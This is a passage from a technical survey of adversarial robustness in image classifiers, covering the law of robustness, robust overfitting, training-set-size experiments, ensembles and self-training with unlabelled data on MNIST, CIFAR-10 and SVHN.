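The last row uses an estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite, from the same kind of measurement that gives slightly more than 10 for MNIST. By this estimate, the networks of 2021 were already large enough. A measured dimension of 40 may be too low, because data concentrated in a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. For example, a sphere of radius 0.14 in 40 dimensions behaves as if it had about 2,000. Nobody has measured the corresponding radius for ImageNet, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

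Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative and list further mismatches. The theorem measures distance in the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments used ℓ∞ perturbations. It also concerns training error and L, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images.

The constant matters too. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, works out an explicit version, in which L is at least

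(η/512) × √(nd/(cQ))

and Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term. Even with η = 1, its largest possible value, and c = 1, this forces L above 1 only when Q is below nd/262,144. For all 784 pixels of MNIST, that is a model with fewer than 180 parameters. Peter didn't try to optimise the constants, and the bump construction confirms that the order nd is right for data on a sphere. But the figures for real data sets assume a constant near 1, which no one has proved.

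### How much depends on the noise

The theorem doesn't apply if the labels contain no noise. For example, if a wide gap separates two classes, a linear score with d + 1 parameters may fit all n points smoothly, however large n is. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting σ² as the difficult part of the task, roughly the error of a reasonably good model, which is a couple of per cent for MNIST.

This reading lowers the parameter estimates. If 2% of ±1 labels are flipped, σ² is about 0.08. Since η can't exceed σ², η/σ is at most 0.28, and the number of parameters needed for L = 1 falls from nd to 0.08·nd. For MNIST with effective dimensions of 15 to 150, that is 70,000 to 700,000 parameters.

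A robust classifier doesn't have to fit mislabelled examples, since memorising noise doesn't help on new data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a learner can avoid the law by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarial training. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, doesn't avoid the law, because it improves the small network's trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

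### The other assumptions

The law requires that the parameters not be too large, because a single number with unlimited digits can store a whole data set. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which one unbounded parameter selects among 2^(2^d) functions. One of these functions fits at least three quarters of the random labels with a Lipschitz constant L far below the law's lower bound.

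For two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units, the law of robustness holds without a bound on the weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves that with m units, L is at least of order η√(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Each unit bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces can't cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has no bend sharper than 2L, which in effect bounds the weights. Each unit has about d parameters, so the rate is the same as √(nd/p). Apart from the logarithmic factor, this settles a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for these networks.

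Isoperimetry is harder to replace. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop this assumption and obtain a bound of order η√(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. They infer that order n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and point out that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, for which nd is 154 million. But they also prove, as Peter recounts, that fitting below the noise level takes at least order nη² parameters, up to logarithms. With that many parameters, η√(n/p) is about 1, so the bound never rules out a function with L of order 1.

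Peter keeps the rate √(nd/p) for data less concentrated than a Gaussian, including many log-concave distributions (with a further loss logarithmic in d). For these data, the theorem requires Q to be at most 61n, and Peter proves that some such limit is unavoidable. When d = 784, the theorem therefore leaves open whether models with between 61n and 784n parameters can fit the data smoothly.

### From the training set to new data

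The bump function shows why the law doesn't bound robust test error. It has zero training error and L of order 1, the best possible combination. But a new random point on the sphere is about 1.4 away from every training input, which puts it outside every bump. The function outputs 0 there, so its predicted label is no better than a guess.

Bubeck and Sellke also derive a generalisation bound from their proof. If the data have few clusters, the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions with Lipschitz constant L (how well the class can match random signs) is at most of order L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithmic factors. Without smoothness, the usual bound is √(p/n). The number of examples that guarantees a small gap between training and test loss therefore falls by a factor of d/L², which is about 31 for d = 784 and L = 5.

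This carries over to robust loss. More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Order Matter* that the highest and lowest scores in a ball around x, as functions of x, also have Lipschitz constant at most L. The robust squared loss depends on f only through these two scores, so its complexity has the same order. On isoperimetric data, smooth models with far fewer than nd/L² parameters therefore have similar robust losses on training and test data. By the law of robustness, these models also cannot fit the noise. Above this range, a smooth fit of the noise becomes possible, but the bound no longer guarantees anything about new data.

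More and colleagues study the connection without assuming isoperimetry. A smooth function that fits the noise at the training inputs also fits it fairly well on the balls around them, so its robust training loss is low. On new data, its robust loss is at least σ². The gap between the two is therefore at least

σ² − ( √(σ² − η) + Lr )²

With σ² = 0.36, a training loss of 0.04, L = 5 and r = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.16. At r = 0, the same formula gives a lower bound of η = 0.32. The guaranteed gap is therefore smaller with an attacker than without one, and it comes entirely from the memorised noise, so it isn't evidence that robustness makes generalisation harder.

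A large gap requires a class with high Rademacher complexity. In a region of diameter 1 with d at least 3, the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L has complexity at most of order (1 + L)·n^(−1/d). More and colleagues combine these facts to show that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), a rate Wu and colleagues had already proved for ordinary loss. The rate arises because some of the n points must lie within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and a function that fits opposite labels at that distance must have a slope of order n^(1/d).

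For images, n^(1/d) is hardly more than 1:

| Data | n | d | n^(1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 1.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3072 | 1.004 |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 200,000 | 1.0001 |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 60,000 | 15 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, intrinsic dimension | 14 million | 40 | 1.5 |

MNIST would need 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶, to raise the first figure to 2. Even at the lowest effective dimensions, the bound is about 2, ignoring constants.

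More and colleagues also prove a bound that explicitly includes the radius r, for functions whose robust loss is small on average. The bound holds only if η exceeds 2C·n^(−1/d), where C depends on d. Since η is at most 1 and n^(−1/d) is about 0.99 for MNIST, the condition fails even for C = 1. The bound covers only squared loss and doesn't involve p, and they don't test it experimentally.

Wu and colleagues use the rate n^(1/d) to suggest, surprisingly, that discarding training data or padding the inputs with extra coordinates may improve robustness when a data set is very large for its dimension. This applies when the learner must fit every noisy label, since more examples then mean more noise to fit. It is not a reason to discard data if some training error is acceptable.

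### A version for classifiers

The law concerns real-valued functions, while a classifier's output jumps from one label to another. von Berg and colleagues therefore replace L with the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. They call this average class stability, and rescaling the score doesn't change it. On isoperimetric data, the distance varies little because it is a smooth function of the input, so a large average means that few inputs are close to the boundary. If the average is 0.3 in 784 dimensions with c = 1, fewer than one input in 5,000 lies within 0.15 of the boundary. On other data, many inputs may be close to the boundary even when the average is large.

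Their theorem covers finite classes of N classifiers, with p = log N at least n. Suppose that the best classifier in the class has a standard error of at least ε, because of noisy labels or because the class is too limited. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is lower than this best error by at least ε then has an average distance of at most order

(1/ε) × √(p/(nd))

when d is large. With p = n = 50,000 and d = 3072, and leaving out ε and constants, that is 1.8% of an input's length. An average distance of order 1 takes order nd parameters, as in the original law. This rate requires mild conditions on the input space and the decision regions. Without them the limit is p/(n√d), which would allow a large average distance with only n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10 instead of 154 million.

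For infinite classes, a small change in the parameters can flip every label. For example, the classifier sign(w·x) does this when w passes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average of |g(x)|/L, the radius that the score guarantees, and obtain the same rate for it.

They tested the trend on networks trained in the ordinary way to at least 99% training accuracy, with five random seeds each:

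- fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units
- convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 1,024
- networks on MNIST whose units output only 0 or 1, so that even the score is discontinuous.

For each test image, several attacks searched within an ℓ2 distance of 2 for the nearest input that the network labelled differently. They found one for more than 90% of images, and the rest were assigned a distance of 2. The average distance generally rose with width in all three groups. On CIFAR-10 it levelled off in the widest fully connected networks, whose test accuracy was only about 50%.

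The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because the distance from the data to the boundary at first fell as the networks grew wider. The narrow networks had trained for longer, taking up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy while the widest took only two, and further training keeps moving the boundary away from the data. When every network trained for seven passes, the distance rose with width throughout.

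These experiments agree with the theorem but don't test its threshold. The layer sizes imply that the fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 had between about 0.4 and 36 million parameters, all well below nd. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the average distance. The distance doesn't have to rise with p just because the limit does, so the observed trend needs a further explanation, perhaps in how the networks train. In a separate test with Gaussian inputs, von Berg and colleagues increased the variance until the data were no longer well concentrated. The widest networks then had smaller distances than narrower ones.

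In theoretical work, whether a large model can fit the data smoothly depends on the kind of model. Peter and von Berg and colleagues cite results by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. The first is a random features model, which trains only the last layer and leaves the first at its random starting values. Its fitted function stays sensitive to small changes in the input however large the model is. The second kind approximates a network by its linear response to small weight changes, and in certain models of this kind, order nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit.

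## Experiments that vary the size of the training set

None of the theorems gives a usable estimate of how many training examples are needed to classify photographs robustly. Experiments study this more directly by training the same kind of network on differently sized subsets of a data set and comparing how standard and robust accuracy rise with the number of examples.

### Nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

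Schmidt and colleagues ran the first direct test, on the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. They drew nested random subsets with balanced classes and trained convolutional networks on each, both in the ordinary way and by adversarial training at several ℓ∞ radii. They then attacked the test images with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over all training radii and network sizes, to measure the difficulty of the data rather than the quality of one network. The best robust accuracy almost always came from the largest training radius.

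On SVHN, which is large enough for the curves to flatten, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy. On all three data sets, reaching any given accuracy took more examples with an attacker than without. This is partly guaranteed, because a classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its standard accuracy. The levelling off on SVHN is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two curves at the same accuracy.

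A large network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images learned to classify them almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was only 47%, about 50 percentage points lower, and its accuracy without an attack was about 87% (the paper calls this figure an error, evidently by mistake). The network was therefore large enough to fit its training data robustly, and the optimiser found such a fit, but the fit didn't generalise to new images. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to the training figure.

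Such curves show how many examples are enough for the training methods tried so far, but they can't rule out that a better method would need fewer. A second experiment in the same paper illustrates this.

### A fixed layer that saves examples

MNIST images are nearly black and white, much like the binary model in which thresholding removes the cost of robustness. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed functions of each pixel value x, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

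max(x − r, 0) and max(x − (1 − r), 0)

At r = 0.1, a black pixel that the attacker has raised to 0.1 gives zero in both functions, as it did before the attack. The layer does not undo changes to white pixels, but the networks still reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer examples. At this radius, the layer came close to the best robustness then known, without any other change to the network or its training.

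The new layer supplied knowledge about the data that the network otherwise had to learn from examples. It added no capacity, since the original network could have learned the two functions by itself. Some of the gap on MNIST therefore came from the network rather than the digits. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, but other kinds of prior knowledge might still help there.

### A repeat with guaranteed accuracy and equal computation

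*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, repeats the subset test with two changes. First, they mostly used networks with Lipschitz constant 1, so their figures are guaranteed lower limits on robust accuracy, here at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Second, when they divided the size of the training set by k, they multiplied the number of passes through it by k, so that every network received the same amount of computation.

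On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised the guaranteed robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit diminished. The results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) suggest an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy starts near chance, rises steadily with each doubling, and flattens as it approaches 100%.

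One network reached 61.7% with the full CIFAR-10 training set. If each doubling of the training set added five points, reaching 90% would take between five and six more doublings, or about 2.5 million images in total. The true number is probably higher because the curve flattens.

Convolutional networks, which build in some knowledge about images, did barely better than fully connected ones when both trained for long enough, although this knowledge is a great advantage in ordinary image classification. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that prior knowledge could reduce the number of examples robustness requires, but convolution, the most common form of such knowledge, apparently helps little here.

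Prach and Lampert also checked whether their networks were too limited. A fully connected network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with almost perfect guaranteed accuracy at radius 1, seven times the usual test radius. A single convolutional design reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy, depending on the loss function. These designs can therefore fit the training data robustly and can generalise, but no one has made them do both at once. Prach and Lampert add that a much larger training set might well require larger networks.

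### What a robust classifier cannot use

A further experiment suggests why the same images teach a robust classifier less. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3072 of them. Prach and Lampert removed some components from every image and trained ordinary networks on what was left:

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Standard test accuracy |
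|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2049 to 3072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3072 | 74% | 86% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The components beyond the 512th hold almost none of the variance, yet they are enough for good standard accuracy. The images differ so little along these directions that a small perturbation can erase the differences, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

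The first 16 components vary enough to withstand an attack. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 could robustly fit 97% of the training images using only these components, but even an ordinary network using them classified only 43% of test images correctly. Robust test accuracy was 35% on the last combination in the table. Robust training can thus fit the training set using large features that are of little use for classifying new images. The experiment doesn't measure how much a better method could extract from the components in between.

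### Robust overfitting

Robust test error depends on the amount of training as well as the amount of data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust error on test images throughout adversarial training. In ordinary training, test error tends to keep falling or stay flat, so people usually train a network for as long as they can. In adversarial training, they found robust overfitting, in which robust test error fell at first and then rose while robust training error continued to fall.

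On CIFAR-10, training ran for 200 passes through the data, with the size of the weight updates cut tenfold after 100 and again after 150. Robust test error reached its minimum shortly after the first cut. Smoother schedules produced smoother curves with the same rise, and none reached as low a minimum. The results for ℓ∞ perturbations, in per cent, were:

| Data set | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Standard test error at the same two times |
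|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 and 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 and 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 and 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 and 50.5 |

On the three smaller data sets, standard error fell slightly while robust error rose, so someone who tracked only standard error would have missed the loss of robustness. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from further training of a published network, whose error fluctuated widely. Robust error also rose for ℓ2 perturbations, by 1.2 to 5.7 points on the smaller data sets and by 31.8 points on ImageNet.

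The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which means using the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a smaller network on the rest. The version they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version at any time during training, so early stopping avoids nearly all of the added error from overfitting.

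Stopping training at the best moment doesn't close the gap between robust and standard error. On CIFAR-10, robust error was 38 points higher than standard error at the end of training and 29 points higher at the best moment.

Early stopping also changed how researchers should read earlier comparisons between training methods. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early and got a robust error of 43.2%. This is about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, the variant by Zhang and colleagues that had seemed much better. The robust error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end.

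The same caution applies to the subset experiments. Eight points of robust accuracy is more than Prach and Lampert gained by doubling the data, although the two studies measure different things. Schmidt and colleagues selected the best training radius and network size for each subset, but not the best time to stop training. If networks trained on smaller subsets overfit more, the curves from that study overstate the need for data. Giving each run the same amount of computation doesn't solve this problem, because it means more passes through the smaller subsets. I would trust a subset experiment most if it stopped each run at its own best point.

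### Suspected causes and other remedies

Network size does not cause the gap between the best robust error during training and the final one. In tests by Rice and colleagues, widening the network lowered both errors, but the final error was clearly higher than the best at every width.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Overfitting was mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. The paper attributes this to changes during training in how the network uses features that several classes share.

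Other explanations concern memorisation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that suddenly become highly confident about particular training examples and then generalise less well. Preventing these jumps in confidence reduced overfitting in ordinary and adversarial training, across several data sets and network designs. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives two possible causes suggested by earlier experiments: memorising examples that the network can't classify robustly in a general way, and sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. It also notes that early stopping and averaging the weights during training help only in part.

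All of these explanations are compatible with a shortage of data. A network may memorise individual examples because it has too few to find a robust pattern they share.

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, with the smaller network on CIFAR-10. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The robust test errors, in per cent, were:

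| Remedy | Lowest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |

At the end of training, none of the other remedies matched early stopping. The ℓ1 penalty, the remedy suggested by the Rademacher bounds for ℓ∞ perturbations, had the highest minimum of all. Only additional unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, brought a clear improvement.

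### How far apart the classes of images lie

If images of different classes were closer together than twice the radius, no amount of data would help. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Restricted ImageNet contains a selection of ImageNet's classes. The smallest distances were:

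| Data set | Radius r | Distance needed (2r) | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is larger than needed, and on MNIST this holds even at the radius of 0.3 that many other studies use.

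Yang and colleagues conclude that accurate and robust classifiers exist for these data, and that current training methods are to blame for not finding them. As further evidence they compared several methods. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had a robust generalisation gap of 50 points and a standard gap of 16, while ordinary training had a standard gap of only 6. They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training and which Rice and colleagues had not tried. The table gives percentages for robust test accuracy and percentage points for the gap:

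| Data set and method | Robust test accuracy, without and with dropout | Robust generalisation gap, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 54.2 and 57.9 | 25.7 and 6.5 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 58.1 and 63.2 | 23.9 and 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 43.5 and 43.1 | 49.9 and 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.6 and 52.3 | 42.7 and 26.5 |

The gaps between training and test accuracy shrank much more than test accuracy rose. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap fell by 16 points because training accuracy dropped by 12 points and test accuracy rose by only 4. A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that a classifier is more robust.

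One reply to the argument from separation is that Yang and colleagues measured data sets, not the distributions behind them. They point this out themselves, though they expect close pairs to be rare. A NeurIPS reviewer also called the theoretical results of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* "fairly restrictive", and those results do assume perfectly separated classes.

A more serious problem is that a learner may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Prach and Lampert prove this with a version of Li and colleagues' grid that has only two values per coordinate. Inputs of different classes are at least 2 apart, so a robust classifier exists at any radius below 1. Yet with 50,000 training examples and only 23 coordinates, every learner's robust accuracy is below 51% when averaged over all possible labellings of the grid.

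They also prove that when classes are separated, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example becomes robust given enough data. If the classes of CIFAR-10 are as far apart as its training images, this guarantee requires more than 10³⁰⁷³ images. That number is only an upper bound on the data needed, but it shows that separation alone gives a very weak guarantee.

Large distances between samples are also normal in high dimensions, even when the classes overlap. In the million-dimensional Gaussian example, robustness takes many more training examples, yet in a sample of 50,000 inputs the closest two from different classes would typically be more than 100 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, although r is only 0.5. This is because two independent inputs almost always differ greatly in at least one of a million coordinates. Measured separation therefore doesn't show whether robustness on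 a dataset takes few training examples or many.

More data or a better algorithm can shrink a generalisation gap, so the dispute over the two is partly a false choice. Robust accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew and the method stayed fixed. Better methods also raised it without more data, but early stopping and dropout added at most about eight points on CIFAR-10. Experiments of this kind cannot rule out a method that would add far more.

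### Votes among robustly trained networks

One such method, suggested by the 2026 proofs, is a vote among robustly trained classifiers, which Hanneke and Shaeiri proposed trying with neural networks. Montasser cites the overfitting that Schmidt and colleagues observed as a sign that adversarially training a single classifier may not be enough. Earlier experiments with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, are similar to the proposed test but differ from it in important ways.

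*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used bagging on networks trained in the ordinary way. The ensembles resisted some attacks considerably better than single networks, but the attacks were simple. The theory wouldn't predict much protection for these ensembles, because it requires each voter to classify the whole neighbourhood of each of its training examples correctly.

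Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, did use adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They compared four arrangements:

- one adversarially trained network
- one wider network with about twice as many parameters
- two networks that trained separately and had their predictions averaged afterwards
- two networks that trained together, against attacks on their average.

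The pair of networks trained together was more robust than a single network with the same number of parameters. Grefenstette and colleagues attribute this to the joint training rather than to averaging networks that were already robust.

That is discouraging for bagging, but it doesn't refute the theory. The two separately trained networks saw the same training images and differed only in their random starting weights, whereas bagging trains each voter on a different part of the data. Two networks also can't form a majority against one network's mistake, so their average is wrong when the mistaken network has high confidence and the correct one has low confidence.

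A proper test would need many networks, each trained on its own random subsample, and an attacker who targets their combined vote. Each network would be trained on about half of the training images in Hanneke and Shaeiri's scheme, and on about 40% on average in Montasser's. At five points per doubling of the training set, each network would lose between five and seven points of robust accuracy, and the vote would have to make up more than that loss to bring any gain. The vote also works only if the networks fail on different inputs, but adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

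The proofs assume that each voter fits all its training neighbourhoods, but networks trained that far show robust overfitting. Stopping early makes each network better on new images but violates the assumption that makes the vote work. An experiment could compare voting among fully trained networks with voting among networks stopped early. If the fully trained networks gained more from voting, that would support the mechanism in the proofs.

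## Experiments that add unlabelled or generated data

Robust accuracy rises with the number of training images, and most of the added images don't need labels. A learner needs labels to learn which answer is right, but it can check whether a classifier is consistent over a neighbourhood without them, by searching for points where the classifier's prediction changes.

For image networks, inconsistency also causes most of the robust error. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust error of 54% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Of those 54 percentage points, 41 come from images that the network labels correctly when they are unperturbed.

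The usual way to combine consistency with accuracy is self-training. An ordinary classifier learns from the labelled examples and then labels the unlabelled inputs. Robust training then uses these predicted labels, called pseudo-labels. The method suits robustness because learning an accurate classifier often takes far fewer labelled examples than learning a robust one.

### Self-training in the Gaussian model

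Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that self-training closes the √d gap in the number of labels for two Gaussian classes with centres θ and −θ.

1. It multiplies each labelled input by its label and averages the results, which gives a linear classifier.
2. It uses this classifier to give every unlabelled input a pseudo-label.
3. It multiplies each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and averages again. This second average is the final classifier.

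In the earlier example with a million dimensions, σ = 20 and r = 0.5, training on one labelled example gives a standard classification error of about 0.6%, so 99.4% of the pseudo-labels are right. Each wrong pseudo-label adds −θ to the sum instead of θ. Together they reduce the signal in the second average to 0.994 − 0.006 = 0.988 of its full size, which the learner can offset with about 2% more inputs. One labelled example and slightly more than 100 unlabelled inputs are therefore enough for robustness, whereas plain averaging needed about 100 labelled examples.

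The pseudo-labels can be much worse than this. If a third of them are wrong, a third of the signal remains, and the learner needs nine times as many inputs. Carmon and colleagues assume that n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most one third. For a robust error of 0.1%, their two guarantees are:

- 4r²√(d·n₀) examples if all have labels
- n₀ labelled examples and 288r²√(d·n₀) unlabelled ones.

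The total number of inputs therefore doesn't fall, and the proven bound rises by a constant factor, but fewer of the inputs need labels. Uesato and colleagues independently proved a similar result for a lower noise level, with a single label and order r²√d unlabelled inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), Zhai, Cai and colleagues instead find the line through the two centres as the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, so they need labels only to determine which end of the line is plus.

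Unlabelled collections usually contain inputs that belong to neither class. Carmon and colleagues model these as noise centred on zero. If a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, the learner needs about 1/α² times as many in total, or 16 times as many when a quarter are relevant.

### How few labels are enough in general

The Gaussian result concerns one family of distributions. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, showed that the number of labels a learner needs in the worst case, given plenty of unlabelled inputs, depends on a dimension V_U. This is the largest number of inputs whose whole neighbourhoods the class can label in every possible way, with one label per neighbourhood, and it is never larger than V. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with ℓ2 neighbourhoods of radius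 r, V_U is about 1/r². At r = 0.1, V_U is about 100 however many coordinates the inputs have, while V is 3,073 for inputs with 3,072 coordinates.

In the realizable setting, order V_U/ε labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learner first treats each classifier as wrong wherever it is inconsistent over U(x), which reduces the dimension of the class from V to V_U. It then uses the labelled examples to learn a classifier with standard classification error ε/3, which need not be robust. It labels the unlabelled inputs with this classifier and runs an agnostic robust learner on the pseudo-labelled data. The best member of the class has robust error at most ε/3 on this data, because it disagrees with at most that share of the pseudo-labels. The robust learner adds at most ε/3, and the wrong pseudo-labels add at most another ε/3, so the final robust error is at most ε.

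V_U can be much smaller than V, as it is for the grid data from the section on network size. V is exponential in d for these data because the class has a robust classifier for every pattern of heights. V_U is 0 because no classifier in the class labels the whole neighbourhood of an input minus if the input is above height ½, or plus if it is below. A learner that knows the class needs no labels, because an input's height determines its label. It still needs exponentially many inputs to learn the pattern, but all of them can be unlabelled.

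The agnostic robust learner determines how many unlabelled inputs are needed. In 2022 the best bound contained the product V·V*. The agnostic learner that Hanneke and Shaeiri published in 2026 reduces the number to order (V + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best robust error on the pseudo-labelled data is only ε/3. Order V/ε labelled examples are now known to be enough on their own, so unlabelled inputs save many labels only where V_U is well below V.

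Unlabelled data saves even fewer labels when no member of the class has zero robust error. If the lowest robust error in the class is β, then on the order of V_U/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, guarantee a robust error of at most 3β + ε. For some classes, no learner with that many labels can get below about 1.5β. With β = 20%, the guarantee is 60% plus ε and the lower bound is about 30%. To come within ε of β, a learner can need as many labels as it would without unlabelled data, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs exactly.

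### Extra photographs without labels

The simplest way to test unlabelled data is to hide the labels of part of an ordinary training set. Uesato and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Carmon and colleagues did it with the large additional part of SVHN. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent.

| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Labelled images | Added images | Labelled only | Added without labels | Added with labels |
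|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

Without labels, the images produced between 91% and 96% of the gain they produced with labels. Uesato and colleagues also deliberately made the pseudo-labels less accurate by training the classifier that assigned them on fewer images. Robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. When 48% were wrong, robust accuracy was still 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels.

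To go beyond the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, both groups turned to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is itself a labelled selection from it. Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They then took the 50,000 pictures per class about which this network was most confident, leaving out near-copies of test images. The results at radius 8/255, in per cent, were:

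| Training method | Added images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published network | none | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, stopped early, same network as below | none | 84.5 | 54.1 |
| Consistency on the added images, no pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0 |

With the same network, adding 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points and also raised standard accuracy. Robust overfitting, which made early stopping necessary in the second run, didn't appear with the added images. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the number of training steps was typical for CIFAR-10 alone.

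In the third row, training that only penalised changes in the predicted label on the unlabelled images gained about two points. This is some evidence against the idea that those images help only by making predictions consistent. Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed pseudo-labels help because they are accurate. The ordinary network that supplied them classified 96% of test images correctly, while a robust network that has to rely on its own predictions classifies fewer than 85% correctly.

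Self-training needed few true labels. With 8,000, it matched the best earlier network trained on all 50,000, although the network that selected the added pictures had learned from every label. The relevance of the added pictures mattered more than the number of true labels. In a smaller network, adding a collection in which half the pictures were relevant still helped noticeably, but adding random pictures barely helped.

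Uesato and colleagues had less success with pictures from the same source. They kept results of web searches for the ten class names and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had no class for "none of these". Using the same design as TRADES, with 34 layers, they measured robust accuracy under a weaker and a stronger attack:

| Network depth | Added images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
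|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (TRADES) | none | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| 34 | 100,000 | 59.4 | 52.6 |
| 34 | 200,000 | 62.2 | 53.4 |
| 34 | 500,000 | 58.0 | 49.0 |
| 106 | 200,000 | 63.7 | 56.3 |

They reported an improvement of almost four points under the stronger attack, but the added images account for less than one point when networks of equal depth are compared. The rest came with the deeper network, which they didn't train without the added images. The network did worse with 500,000 images than with 200,000, which they attributed to more images from outside the ten classes. Most of the gain measured under the weaker attack also disappeared under the stronger one.

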